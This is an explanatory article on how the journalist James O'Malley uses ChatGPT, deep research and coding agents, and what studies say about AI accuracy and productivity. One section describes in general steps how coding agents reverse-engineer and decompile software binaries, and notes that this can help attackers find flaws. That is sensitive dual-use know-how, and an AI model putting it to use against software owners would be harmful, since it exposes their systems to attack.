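# James O'Malley on using AI tools in everyday life and work

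## Who is James O'Malley, and which AI tools does he write about?

James O'Malley is a British freelance writer on politics and technology. Since 2023 he has argued that AI chatbots are useful in ordinary life and work, mostly by describing how he uses them himself. He once edited the technology site Gizmodo UK, and his Inverse contributor biography, *James O'Malley*, lists The Spectator, Wired, The Telegraph and the New Statesman among the outlets he has written for since. Most of his writing on AI appears in his Substack newsletter, *Odds and Ends of History*. He also co-hosts the podcast YIMBY Pod with Martin Robbins, much of it about why Britain builds so slowly. It began in March 2025 as The Abundance Agenda, according to the episode list *Explore every episode of the podcast YIMBY Pod*. He writes code as a hobby.

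The newsletter changed how O'Malley earns his living. In an essay marking a year of paid subscriptions, he recalled starting out writing articles like "Top 10 iPhone cases 2013" for £40 each, then spending about a decade pitching ideas to editors and topping up his income by ghost-writing copy for corporate websites. He expected AI to destroy nearly all of that "lower tier" writing, since companies can get filler text from a chatbot for less. He regards the newsletter, where he recommends AI tools, as his protection against that loss. At the time of the essay, it paid for around two days of his working week. By June 2026, Reletter's directory page for *Odds and Ends of History* listed 386 issues and hundreds of paying readers.

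### His writing on AI, 2023 to 2026

O'Malley took to ChatGPT early. OpenAI, an American AI company, launched the chatbot in November 2022, and by March 2023 O'Malley (2023), in *Tech Talk*, his column for Reader's Digest UK, was likening it to a jump straight from the Wright Brothers to a Boeing 747. The main pieces since then are these:

- Spring 2023: in an essay for a technology site, TechFinitive's *ChatGPT is the real deal*, he argued that ChatGPT would change everyday work even if all AI development stopped at once (free to read).
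- Late January 2025: in *DeepSeek isn't a victory for the AI sceptics* he argued that a much cheaper Chinese model would spread AI further, and so did not prove its doubters right.
- December 2025: O'Malley's *How AI has made my life better* set out his day-to-day uses of ChatGPT and asked why his experience differed so much from other people's (free).
- 17 February 2026: O'Malley's *How I've used AI to improve my work* described software that he had built with an AI coding tool (paywalled after the introduction).
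- 29 October 2026: O'Malley's *9 ways AI has continued to improve my life* brought the account up to date (paywalled after the introduction).
- 25 November 2026: O'Malley's *Software changed forever a few months ago* argued that AI can now take apart almost any finished program, and that this upends the software business (paywalled after the introduction).

Two of those dates are estimates. The TechFinitive essay is undated, but it includes a tweet posted on 5 April 2023, so it came out then or soon after. A copy of Bored Reading, a site that lists new blog posts, shows the DeepSeek piece as six days old on 3 February 2025, so it was published around 28 January.

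The free openings of O'Malley's 2026 posts make his general claims and explain the tools, but most of the detail about what he made is behind a paywall. That detail matters to his case because he argues by example. In *Tell me about your best AI builds!*, a free post asking readers for their own projects, O'Malley (2026) wrote that people need to see AI do something practical and relatable before they understand what it implies.

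In these pieces, O'Malley nearly always uses "AI" to mean large language models (LLMs), programs that are trained on very large amounts of text and produce text or code on request. LLM products changed so much between 2023 and 2026 that his early and late pieces describe quite different tools. In October 2026 he wrote that rereading his post from the previous December "feels like looking back at life in the Stone Age".

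### ChatGPT without the web

In early 2023, ChatGPT worked only from its training and what the user typed in. An article from the University of Sydney (2022), written days after the launch, described this as a practical problem because the chatbot could not look up anything new. In his TechFinitive essay, O'Malley similarly wrote that ChatGPT had no connection to the live internet, had no access to a user's documents, and did not easily plug into other software. He called it a toy for developers and "curious nerds", though people he knew already used it at work.

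A chatbot of this kind was best at reworking material the user supplied, such as turning a speaker's biography from the first person into the third. Asking it questions of fact was riskier, because an LLM with nothing to consult still produces a fluent answer, which sometimes contains hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). O'Malley, who recognized this limit at the time, did not expect AI to report the news accurately any time soon and recommended it for jobs that start from an existing text or dataset.

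ChatGPT gained web access in stages. According to PrivacyTools, a wiki, the first ChatGPT plugins appeared in March 2023, and ChatGPT's own search feature followed in October 2024 and reached all logged-in users that December. From then on, ChatGPT could draw on pages it had just retrieved and link to them, so users could check its answers against those pages.

### Instant models and reasoning models

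O'Malley attributes much of his satisfaction with AI to the type of model he picks. His December 2025 post divides models into "instant" ones, which answer at once, and "reasoning" ones, which work through intermediate steps first and so take longer. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in late 2024 and o3 in 2025. O'Malley says he started using ChatGPT for serious work with those two models, and by December 2025 he was using GPT-5.1 Thinking for almost everything.

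An instant model deals with a question as follows:

1. The software splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. The model calculates how likely each possible next token is, and the software picks one of the likely ones.
3. The software adds that token to the text, and the model repeats the calculation on the slightly longer text.
4. Each token goes straight to the user as part of the answer, until a special token marks the end.

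The weakness is in the last step, where the model begins its answer before it has worked anything out. If the opening is wrong, the rest of the answer builds on the error.

A reasoning model produces tokens in the same way but spends many of them before the answer starts:

1. The model first generates working. It may restate the problem, break it into parts, try an approach, check the result and drop the approach if the check fails.
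2. The working stays in the text that the model calculates from, so everything that comes later depends on it.
3. When the working ends, the model generates the answer. The user sees the answer, usually with the working hidden, shortened or folded away behind a button.

O'Malley mentions a well-known stumbling block for AI models, counting the letters in "strawberry". A model receives the word as one or a few tokens rather than ten letters, so an immediate answer is close to a guess. If the model first writes the letters out one by one, it can count them.

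Developers also train the model on large numbers of problems with checkable answers, especially in mathematics and programming, adjusting it to make the kinds of reasoning that led to right answers more likely. Telling an ordinary model to take its time also helps, but much less.

O'Malley's simpler explanation is that a reasoning model "basically loops its responses back into the model a few times over", much as a person improves a hastily typed paragraph by rereading it before pressing send. The model's output does become its input, but that happens in every LLM, including instant ones, each time the software adds a token. A reasoning model also usually generates one continuous stretch of working, short for an easy question and very long for a hard one, and then the answer, rather than looping a finished answer several times as his description suggests. An article in the London Review of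 Books notes that DeepSeek and Google both let users inspect the reasoning, and describes it as long-winded, with verbal tics in DeepSeek's case that make the model seem anxious. It looks more like rough notes than a series of drafts. Those notes do include rereading and correction, so O'Malley's comparison describes the effect better than the mechanism.

O'Malley's own evidence for the difference is anecdotal, and he calls it subjective. In his best example, his partner was trying to replace a bathroom door handle, and O'Malley asked ChatGPT for help using its voice and video mode. That mode ran on the instant version of GPT-5.1 because live conversation needs quick replies, and it kept repeating the same unhelpful suggestions. The story illustrates the difference but doesn't test it well, because the model was also working from live video of an unfamiliar mechanism, and nobody put the same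 question to the reasoning version.

A model that works for longer is slower and costs more to run. In the week that DeepSeek's r1 model alarmed investors, Fortune (2025) pointed out that r1 was cheap to train but still expensive to run, especially for anyone who wanted it to "think" for longer. In *On DeepSeek's r1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the price of a chatbot's answer seldom matters much, except with o1, which used so much computing on each answer that a cheaper model could be the better choice even if its answers were slightly worse. Cost and delay also help explain why so many people mainly encounter instant models. O'Malley's example is the AI summary at the top of Google's search results, which has to appear immediately and which he considers terrible.

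### Deep research

Deep research is a chatbot feature that combines a reasoning model with web search. The user asks a question, and the model works out what to look for, runs searches and opens some of the results. It then uses what it finds to choose its next searches. After some minutes, and often dozens of pages, it writes a summary with links to its sources. OpenAI added the feature to ChatGPT in February 2025, and O'Malley now asks for one of these summaries whenever he starts a new article.

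Deep research does most of the reading that an ordinary search leaves to the user. The model may choose a poor source, misread a good one, or link a claim to a page that does not support it. Users can find these errors only if they open the links.

### Coding agents

O'Malley taught himself a little programming as a teenager and has written small tools for himself ever since, mostly to collect or rearrange data. In 2023 he modestly called himself "a deeply terrible programmer", and in 2025 he compared using PHP, his preferred language, to driving a Nissan Micra. But he can tell an AI precisely what he wants in a programmer's terms, and he has some idea of what has gone wrong when the result fails, so his results are not a reliable guide to what a complete beginner would get.

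In his first years with ChatGPT he did the fetching and carrying. He described a script, the chatbot wrote it, and he copied the code into a file and ran it. If it failed, he went back and explained the problem. A coding agent takes over that part. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), passing on a definition by the writer Chip Huyen, describes agents in general as LLM systems that plan an approach and use tools to carry it out. For a coding agent the tools are the files and commands on the user's own computer. The best known are OpenAI's Codex, which O'Malley uses, and Claude Code, from the rival company Anthropic. O'Malley explains that the user points the program at a folder and the AI then writes code and changes the files there by itself. In more detail, the cycle runs like this:

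1. The user says in ordinary language what the software should do.
2. The agent lists the files in the folder and reads the ones that seem relevant.
3. It writes new code or edits what is there.
4. It runs the program, or a set of tests.
5. It reads the output, including any error messages, changes the code and runs it again.
6. It stops when the program works as far as it can tell, or when it needs a decision from the user.

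The running and rereading make the biggest difference. A chatbot that only writes code can't tell whether the code works, while an agent gets an error message that shows the faulty line. But a program can run without errors and still do the wrong thing, such as adding up the wrong column of a spreadsheet, and then the user has to notice the mistake.

Vibe coding means making software by describing it to an AI, with little or no code written by hand. Agents made it practical for people like O'Malley. He dates the change to the winter of 2025–26, and quotes OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, who thought that AI coding had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence around December 2025". O'Malley wrote his February 2026 post after a couple of weeks of building his own tools with Codex.

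His November 2026 essay is about using the same agents on other people's software. Companies usually sell a program as machine code, which a processor can run but people can barely read. Reverse engineering means working out how a program functions from that code, and it used to take rare skill and a lot of patience. InfoQ's *Reverse Engineer Anything Project Brings AI Agents to Binary Analysis* (2026) describes a free tool that connects Claude Code and Codex to the programs that experts use for this work, such as Ghidra and IDA. A developer can then have the agent inspect a program, trace which parts call which others, and find out how a particular feature works. More than 200,000 people have starred the project on the code-sharing site GitHub. O'Malley concludes that every app ever made "can, in theory, be taken apart like Lego". That goes further than InfoQ's description, which covers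 examining a program but not rebuilding one.

### "Naive AI boosterism"

In December 2025, O'Malley self-mockingly described himself as an outlier in his profession and social circles for "my naive AI boosterism". He had already admitted in his 2023 essay that he worried other journalists would laugh at him if he turned out to be wrong. Even so, by October 2026 he could hardly imagine living without AI, and ChatGPT was the first app he opened on his laptop.

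O'Malley makes a fairly narrow case for AI, claiming that LLMs are useful to someone like him. He is willing to leave open whether the technology companies' investments will pay off and whether their leaders are a bad influence. He is often gloomy about the wider effects. In the 2023 essay he already foresaw millions of jobs in doubt, fake images and text at enormous scale, and decisions about mortgages and court cases made by systems that nobody can inspect. More recently he has written about national security. In December 2026, *Only a good guy with an AI can stop a bad guy* (O'Malley, 2026) quoted an article in the magazine Persuasion in which he warns of an "unprecedented security threat" because Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months.

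## What does he use AI for day to day, and how does he check the answers?

In December 2025, after the American commentator Molly Jong-Fast dismissed AI on Bluesky, O'Malley wrote a post listing what he had used LLMs for over the previous few weeks. Nearly all of these uses involved ChatGPT.

### The uses he lists

ChatGPT has largely replaced Google for him. He once wondered how manufacturers test a new airliner with people on board, and whether the crew take parachutes. He could have pieced together an answer from search results in several minutes, but ChatGPT answered his exact question faster and let him ask follow-ups. He also prefers a clean chat window to ten browser tabs, especially on a phone. He admits that this shift scares him, because he makes his living from content.

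He used ChatGPT heavily on a trip to Mexico City. When he asked for the best museums, it gave him much the same list as Google would. But it also had information about his interests, and when he asked for suggestions to match them, it offered political and historical sights and the city's Bus Rapid Transit system. A few months before the trip, tickets for lucha libre wrestling were not yet on sale, so he asked ChatGPT to keep checking the web, mostly Spanish-language websites. A couple of weeks later he got an email saying he could book. On his last day he photographed a small protest blocking a street and asked ChatGPT what was going on. The protesters turned out to be indigenous street vendors, unhappy with how the state was treating them.

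Some of his questions have no practical purpose. He once asked how a society could keep order if anyone with £1,000 could build a bomb as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. That led to a conversation about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention could make the devastation of civilisation almost certain unless states policed people far more closely. ChatGPT's proposals included total surveillance and collective punishment for whole districts. O'Malley then had it write a short story set in this world, and he thought the story was half-decent. He had little to check because the scenario was hypothetical.

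At work, he has ChatGPT write small scripts and terminal commands, and prepare briefings on the politicians he interviews for his podcast. The briefings set out a guest's positions on subjects such as housing and energy, which Wikipedia does not always make clear. He doesn't have it write his articles. He tells readers that "all of the words you are reading now are written by me", though ChatGPT sorted his past prompts into the categories he used as the post's headings.

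### One article from start to finish

O'Malley gives his writing about Sunday trading as an example of a piece that began with deep research. In England, shops larger than 280 square metres can open for only six hours on a Sunday, and O'Malley's *It’s time to end the Sunday Trading farce* argues for dropping the limit. He has not published his chats about it, so the steps below combine the finished article with his account of his usual routine:

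1. **Research.** O'Malley picks the subject, and ChatGPT produces a deep research summary that includes earlier attempts to change the law.
2. **Selection.** He decides which facts he needs and opens the links behind them. The article covers a 2006 review that led to nothing, longer hours on eight Sundays around the 2012 Olympics, and a 2016 plan to let councils decide, which MPs voted down.
3. **Argument.** This part is his own. He wanted to say that longer hours would help the economy, and he had found a 2006 analysis that put the gain at about £1.4 billion a year. But he doubted that its assumptions still held after two decades, so he argued mainly from convenience instead.
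4. **Writing.** He writes the text, often around midnight. If he gets stuck, he sometimes pastes in the draft and asks "Is this shit?" ChatGPT reassures him, then suggests ways to improve the structure or strengthen weak sections.
5. **Fact-checking.** He pastes in the finished text with the words "Factcheck this". The model picks out the factual claims and compares them with what it can find on the web, and he decides what to change.
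6. **Proofreading.** He asks for a check of spelling, grammar, missing words and flow in UK English. The prompt forbids comment on the tone, because earlier models kept telling him to cut his jokes. It also tells the model to list the changes rather than repeat the text, so the model never gets to rewrite his prose.

O'Malley says the fact-check is extremely thorough, though he is sure it misses things. The Sunday trading article contains at least one small error. It says eight years had passed since the 2016 attempt, but it also advertises an episode of a podcast that began in March 2025, so the figure should have been nine. He describes "Factcheck this" as a fairly recent habit, so he may have written the article before he adopted it.

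### When is an answer good enough?

O'Malley checks an answer more carefully when more depends on it. He accepts ChatGPT's list of sights in Tokyo or explanation of photosynthesis without checking, because he knows roughly what a reasonable answer looks like and a mistake would do little harm. When he needs to be accurate, especially in his writing, he is suspicious of extraordinary claims. He also opens the references to see whether the sources are credible and whether the answer reflects them properly.

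O'Malley's example of failure is a bathroom door handle that ChatGPT's voice mode could not help with. The eventual fix was to hit the handle with a massive mallet. The failure did him little harm, since anyone who tries bad advice on a door handle finds out at once that it doesn't work, whereas a wrong date in a research summary can go unnoticed.

Suspicion of extraordinary claims is a weak filter because an LLM's errors are often plausible. Opening the references is a better safeguard, but many people don't do it. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a representative UK study that Ipsos carried out for the publishers' body AOP. Only 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click even one media link in an answer. That figure includes trivial questions, where O'Malley wouldn't click either, and publishers have an interest because they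 lose visitors when nobody clicks. Still, his good results depend partly on opening references, which most users don't seem to do.

### Does checking use up the time saved?

A reader objected under the post that checking an unfamiliar answer for hidden mistakes surely takes as long as doing the research from scratch. The reader added that people who do their own research at least know when it is sketchy, and find interesting things by accident.

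O'Malley avoids some of this work because he checks only the claims he plans to use. A summary might contain sixty claims when the article needs a dozen. Confirming a claim on a linked page is also usually quicker than finding the page himself. But links don't show what a summary has left out. If the summary had omitted an attempt to reform Sunday trading, he could have found out only by doing some research of his own.

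Whether he comes out ahead depends on a simple sum:

net gain = time saved − checking time − (expected number of missed errors × cost of each one)

**All the numbers in this example are invented.** Suppose that research by hand takes 180 minutes and reading an AI summary takes 20, which saves 160 minutes. The article uses 12 claims from the summary, and one claim in ten is wrong, so he should expect 1.2 errors. Checking a claim takes five minutes and catches nine errors out of ten, so checking all 12 would leave 0.12 expected errors. He spends 120 minutes on corrections and apologies for each error that reaches print.

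For comparison, suppose a list of ten tourist sights saves 20 minutes. The error rate is the same and checks work equally well, but each check takes three minutes and each mistake wastes only ten minutes.

| Invented case (minutes) | Time saved | Checking time | Expected cost of missed errors | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article, claims checked | 160 | 60 | 14.4 | 85.6 |
| Article, nothing checked | 160 | 0 | 144 | 16 |
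| Article on an obscure subject, 15 minutes per check | 160 | 180 | 14.4 | −34.4 |
| Tourist sights, all checked | 20 | 30 | 1 | −11 |
| Tourist sights, nothing checked | 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

With these numbers, O'Malley is right to check his articles and to leave answers about tourist sights unchecked. The reader is also right if a check takes more than about 12 minutes, because the article then takes longer with AI than without it. The calculation slightly understates the benefit of AI because it assumes that research by hand contains no errors. It also leaves out the value of things people find by accident.

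*I asked ChatGPT…*, an undated essay on the word-history site Wordorigins, describes a test of ChatGPT's research tool on an obscure subject, the history of words and phrases. The tool hallucinated and gave only superficial answers, and the writer concluded that using it was more work than starting from scratch. Checking a word's history can mean tracking down old printed sources, which takes far longer than opening a link to a parliamentary vote.

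A missed error may also take up other people's time, so a writer who considers only his own time will check too little. *Spreading misinformation by trusting ChatGPT* (Boris, 2025) describes a false claim from o3, one of the models O'Malley first used for serious work. A blogger published the claim with a link only to ChatGPT's output, and another writer, David Barry, had to work out where it had come from.

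### How reliable are the answers?

The one-in-ten error rate above is made up, and no study has measured the real rate for O'Malley's kind of work. Two large tests provide different kinds of indirect evidence.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models get easy questions right every time. The Google team wrote 136 questions that at least three out of four people could answer without help, often in about a minute. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers added three close variants of each question, making 544 in all, and asked 18 models every question six times.

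They scored the answers in two main ways. The single-try score is the percentage of correct answers. The consistency score estimates the chance that a model would answer all four versions of a question correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers. This is a severe test. If a model answers three versions perfectly and gets the fourth right five times out of six, it scores just 33% for that set, because only five of the 15 ways to pick four of those six answers avoid the wrong one.

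The five best models got 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 85.8% for consistency. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% for consistency. The gap was wider further down the list, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 91.2% on single tries but 63.0% for consistency.

O'Malley would probably get better results than these scores suggest. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, and they allowed no web search. Misread images also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, while O'Malley mostly works with text. Using AI on his photograph of the protest was riskier than using it for research summaries, at least in this respect.

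The results on images also cast some doubt on his view that the AI got stuck on the door handle because he was using the instant model. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its consistency score rose by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic questions but by only three on visual ones. They used still images rather than live video, but a slower model might well have got stuck too.

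The test is also relevant to "Factcheck this", which asks a model to check work that a similar model helped to research. About half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from answers that varied between tries. Asking again can reveal an answer that varies, but it probably won't catch an error that the model makes every time, unless the web search finds a page that contradicts it. O'Malley can't rely on the model to sound unsure, either, because OpenAI's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in only 7% of the failed cases that the researchers examined.

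The other test is closer to his work because it covered news and required the assistants to give sources. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and how they handled opinion.

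They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini raised the average, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 36% for ChatGPT.

A bad source mostly wastes time for someone who opens the links, because he can see that the page doesn't support the claim. ChatGPT had a significant sourcing problem in 24% of its answers, so this would happen to him fairly often. Missing context is harder to notice. How often answers have problems also depends heavily on the subject. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant problems in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Much of the politics that O'Malley covers is more like the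 trade war question, although the history of Sunday trading law is closer to the World Cup one.

The study is now old, and it tested the free products rather than the reasoning models he chooses. Answers were already improving. In the BBC's part of the research, the share with significant problems fell from 51% in its first round to 37%. The EBU (2025) said in a press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no 2026 repeat seems to have appeared. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) was still citing the 2025 figures in July.

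Neither test compared chatbots with the search engine that O'Malley has mostly given up. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, did so in August 2026. They put 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One asked why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and repeated them uncritically less often than the search engines did. The AI summaries above search results, which O'Malley also dislikes, did worse. His switch from Google to ChatGPT looks sensible for avoiding propaganda, though that is only one part of getting the facts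 right.

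## What has he built with AI, and do studies find similar gains?

Code is easier to check than research, because O'Malley can run it and see what happens. Coding was also one of the first jobs he gave to ChatGPT. In his 2023 essay for TechFinitive, he described getting help with some JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, and finishing in "minutes, instead of hours".

### From scripts to applications

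Soon after ChatGPT's launch, O'Malley realised that he could ask it for a script to download data from one place and put it into a database in another, and get something mostly right. Such a script fetches a page or file, extracts details such as dates and prices, and saves them as rows in a table. Extracting the details often requires a regular expression, or regex, a compact and hard-to-read pattern for finding text. Getting answers from the database may require a JOIN query, which combines several tables. In December 2025 O'Malley hoped never to write a regex or a JOIN query again. By then ChatGPT wrote almost all of the code for small scripts, which used to involve "several hours of me raging at my computer", though it didn't always get the code right first time.

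His most routine example is the video version of his podcast. YouTube needs a video file, so every week he asks ChatGPT for a command that combines the audio with a still image. The command runs ffmpeg, a free program that converts sound and video. He hasn't published his own version, but a simple one looks like this:

`ffmpeg -loop 1 -i cover.png -i episode.mp3 -shortest episode.mp4`

The command repeats the picture, adds the sound, and stops when the sound ends. He finds this much quicker than opening his video editor. Saving and reusing the command would be even quicker, since little except the file names should change from week to week.

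By February 2026, O'Malley was using Codex to build whole applications. He calls them "real, useful applications that I am now using regularly", but his list of them is behind a paywall. Other journalists report similar projects. In Platformer's *Claude Code for writers*, Casey Newton describes making a website in about an hour and a searchable archive of 818 newsletters in under half an hour.

### Taking finished software apart

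In his essay of 25 November 2026 on reverse engineering, O'Malley attributes nearly all of a recent rise in serious security incidents to AI's new ability to reverse-engineer programs. He cites an announcement by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that it had secretly been working to protect the software that controls thousands of supermarket fridges and freezers. In the free part of the essay, he gives no evidence that AI caused the incidents, though an agent that can read a program can certainly help an attacker find its flaws.

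He has himself tried reverse engineering. Two days later, in *AI is changing history*, O'Malley (2026) put "My own latest reverse-engineered project" at the top of a list of links, and "latest" implies there had been others. His description of the project is paywalled. The subtitle mentions "an Amiga revival" (the Amiga was a home computer of the 1980s and 1990s), but the free text doesn't connect this with the project.

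Reverse engineering suits coding agents because they can test their work against the original. The clearest case is matching decompilation, in which hobbyists try to recover a game's source code, the readable text that its programmers wrote. An agent can do it as follows:

1. It reads the machine code for one small part of the game and writes source code that might have produced it.
2. It compiles that source code, ideally with the compiler that the original developers used. A compiler is the program that turns source code into machine code.
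3. It compares the new machine code with the old.
4. If they differ, it uses the differences to revise the source code and tries again. If they match, it goes on to the next part.

The agent can repeat this thousands of times without asking anyone to check the result. O'Malley's own tools have no original to match, so he has to spot their mistakes himself. A copy that only has to behave like the original is also harder to test. The agent can give both programs the same input and compare the results, but that won't reveal differences in situations nobody tried.

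*Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a set of reverse-engineering problems. GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0% of them in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The older GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 55.9% and 68.7%.

This progress has upset some of the people who used to do the work by hand. On 15 October 2026 decomp.dev, a website that tracked hobbyists' progress in decompiling games, announced that it was shutting down. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, quotes its administrator, known as Encounter, as saying that a moderately sized game used to take several active contributors years. AI had made the work far faster, but people were also using it to complete unfinished human projects and contributing little or nothing back. Others rushed out "half-baked, barely-functional" versions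 of games that volunteers were still decompiling. Encounter thought the site's progress counters, which had once kept people motivated, had become "a hollow numbers game". Radar Digital's *AI game ports divide preservation communities* (2026) reports that the site disabled its public index but will keep its records of existing projects.

Koebler also describes AI-made clones of Adobe and Microsoft design and office software. The clones mostly work, but they are in a legal grey area. They support O'Malley's view that copying software has become much easier. Customers may not abandon the originals, though, because companies also buy support, security updates and a vendor they can hold responsible.

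### The "ten billion" argument

O'Malley's case for AI's economic importance starts with small jobs like the ffmpeg command. In the 2023 essay he described a friend who ran communications for a professional organisation and used ChatGPT to write event invitations and Excel formulas. O'Malley guessed that AI could speed up "approximately ten billion" other little tasks. He asked readers to imagine everyone on the planet saving a few seconds on every boring piece of admin. Saving ten seconds ten billion times would free about 28 million hours.

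The multiplication is correct, but it gives a total of hours saved, and the economy grows only if people use those hours productively. Someone who finishes an invitation five minutes early might start the next job, take a break or wait for a colleague to approve it. A break is worth having, but it doesn't produce anything. Small savings may also be too scattered to use, as when a person saves five minutes by taking ten seconds less on each of thirty tasks.

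Economists forecast with a more careful version of the same multiplication. They multiply the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two well-known papers from 2024, one by Daron Acemoglu and the other by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. The three economists used the same formula, but the two papers' results are very different because the numbers put into it were different.

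### Does more code mean more software?

Programming offers the best test of the missing step because it leaves detailed records of both the work and the result. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before accepting. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

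Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. To estimate how much of this came from AI, the researchers measured how each developer's output changed after they started using it, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is a factor of 1.46. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use. The true figure could be anywhere between roughly 1.5 and 2.09, because the comparison can't detect any benefit that reached everybody at once. The estimate is also less reliable than one from a randomised trial, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

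The extra work doesn't seem to have been padding. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share that developers later reversed didn't rise. But the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the checking. As He and colleagues acknowledge, these figures don't measure the value of the added code.

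Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, to the release of a program. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users at the time of adoption might have been using AI privately. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

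| Stage of the work | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers wrote about 17 times as much code but released only 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, which means that one can hardly replace the other.

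A simplified version of their model shows how strict this limit is. Suppose that a stage of production depends equally on code, X, and human review, H. The equal weights are invented, but the exponent of −3 follows from the estimate, as (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25:

output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If X and H both start at 1, so does output. Doubling the code while review stays the same raises output to 1.21. Ten times as much code raises it to 1.26, and adding even more code doesn't raise it further. Getting much more out of this stage requires faster review.

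The researchers also counted new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps rose overall from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or users may take a while to find them.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar obstacle in the records of 718 firms. AI agents raised coding productivity, but reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision, so the gains didn't fully show up in the firms' software output. The two studies are fairly strong evidence against estimating total gains by multiplying time saved by the number of tasks, but they don't make O'Malley's account of his own work less believable. In MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer says developers report doing "in a matter of minutes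 what used to take an entire day", which is almost exactly what O'Malley wrote in 2023.

### Are programmers faster, or do they just feel faster?

O'Malley didn't time his JavaScript job, and people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial of this between February and June 2025. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces its design: 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had saved them 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with AI than without it.

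They had therefore underestimated their time with AI by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19 ÷ 0.80). If O'Malley remembered a job as nine times faster and was wrong by the same factor, it would still have been six times faster. He also never wrote the same JavaScript without help, so the "hours" in his comparison are a guess.

The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. According to *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but the margins of error for both groups included a slowdown. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) judged the results unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if it meant working without AI.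 Those developers may well have been the ones who benefited most from it. The researchers thought AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, but they called their data "only very weak evidence" of how much, as quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*.

METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or its newer Fable 5. The Fable group got as far in about 4.4 hours as the Opus group did in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot had no group without AI, but it suggests that we can learn little from 2025 results about the tools O'Malley uses now.

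### Small savings in offices

O'Malley's friend with the invitations had an office job, and trials of office assistants are more relevant to the "ten billion" argument than studies of programmers are. In 2025 the UK government published results from a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. Around 20,000 civil servants used it for three months and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. That is about 6% of a working day, but the figure is based on self-assessment, which the developers in METR's study got wrong.

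The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own pilot of 1,000 Copilot licences and found no evidence that time savings had improved productivity. It had collected little data on productivity, so the evaluation doesn't rule out an improvement. In the tasks it observed, Copilot users summarised reports faster and better than other staff, but analysed data in Excel more slowly and less well.

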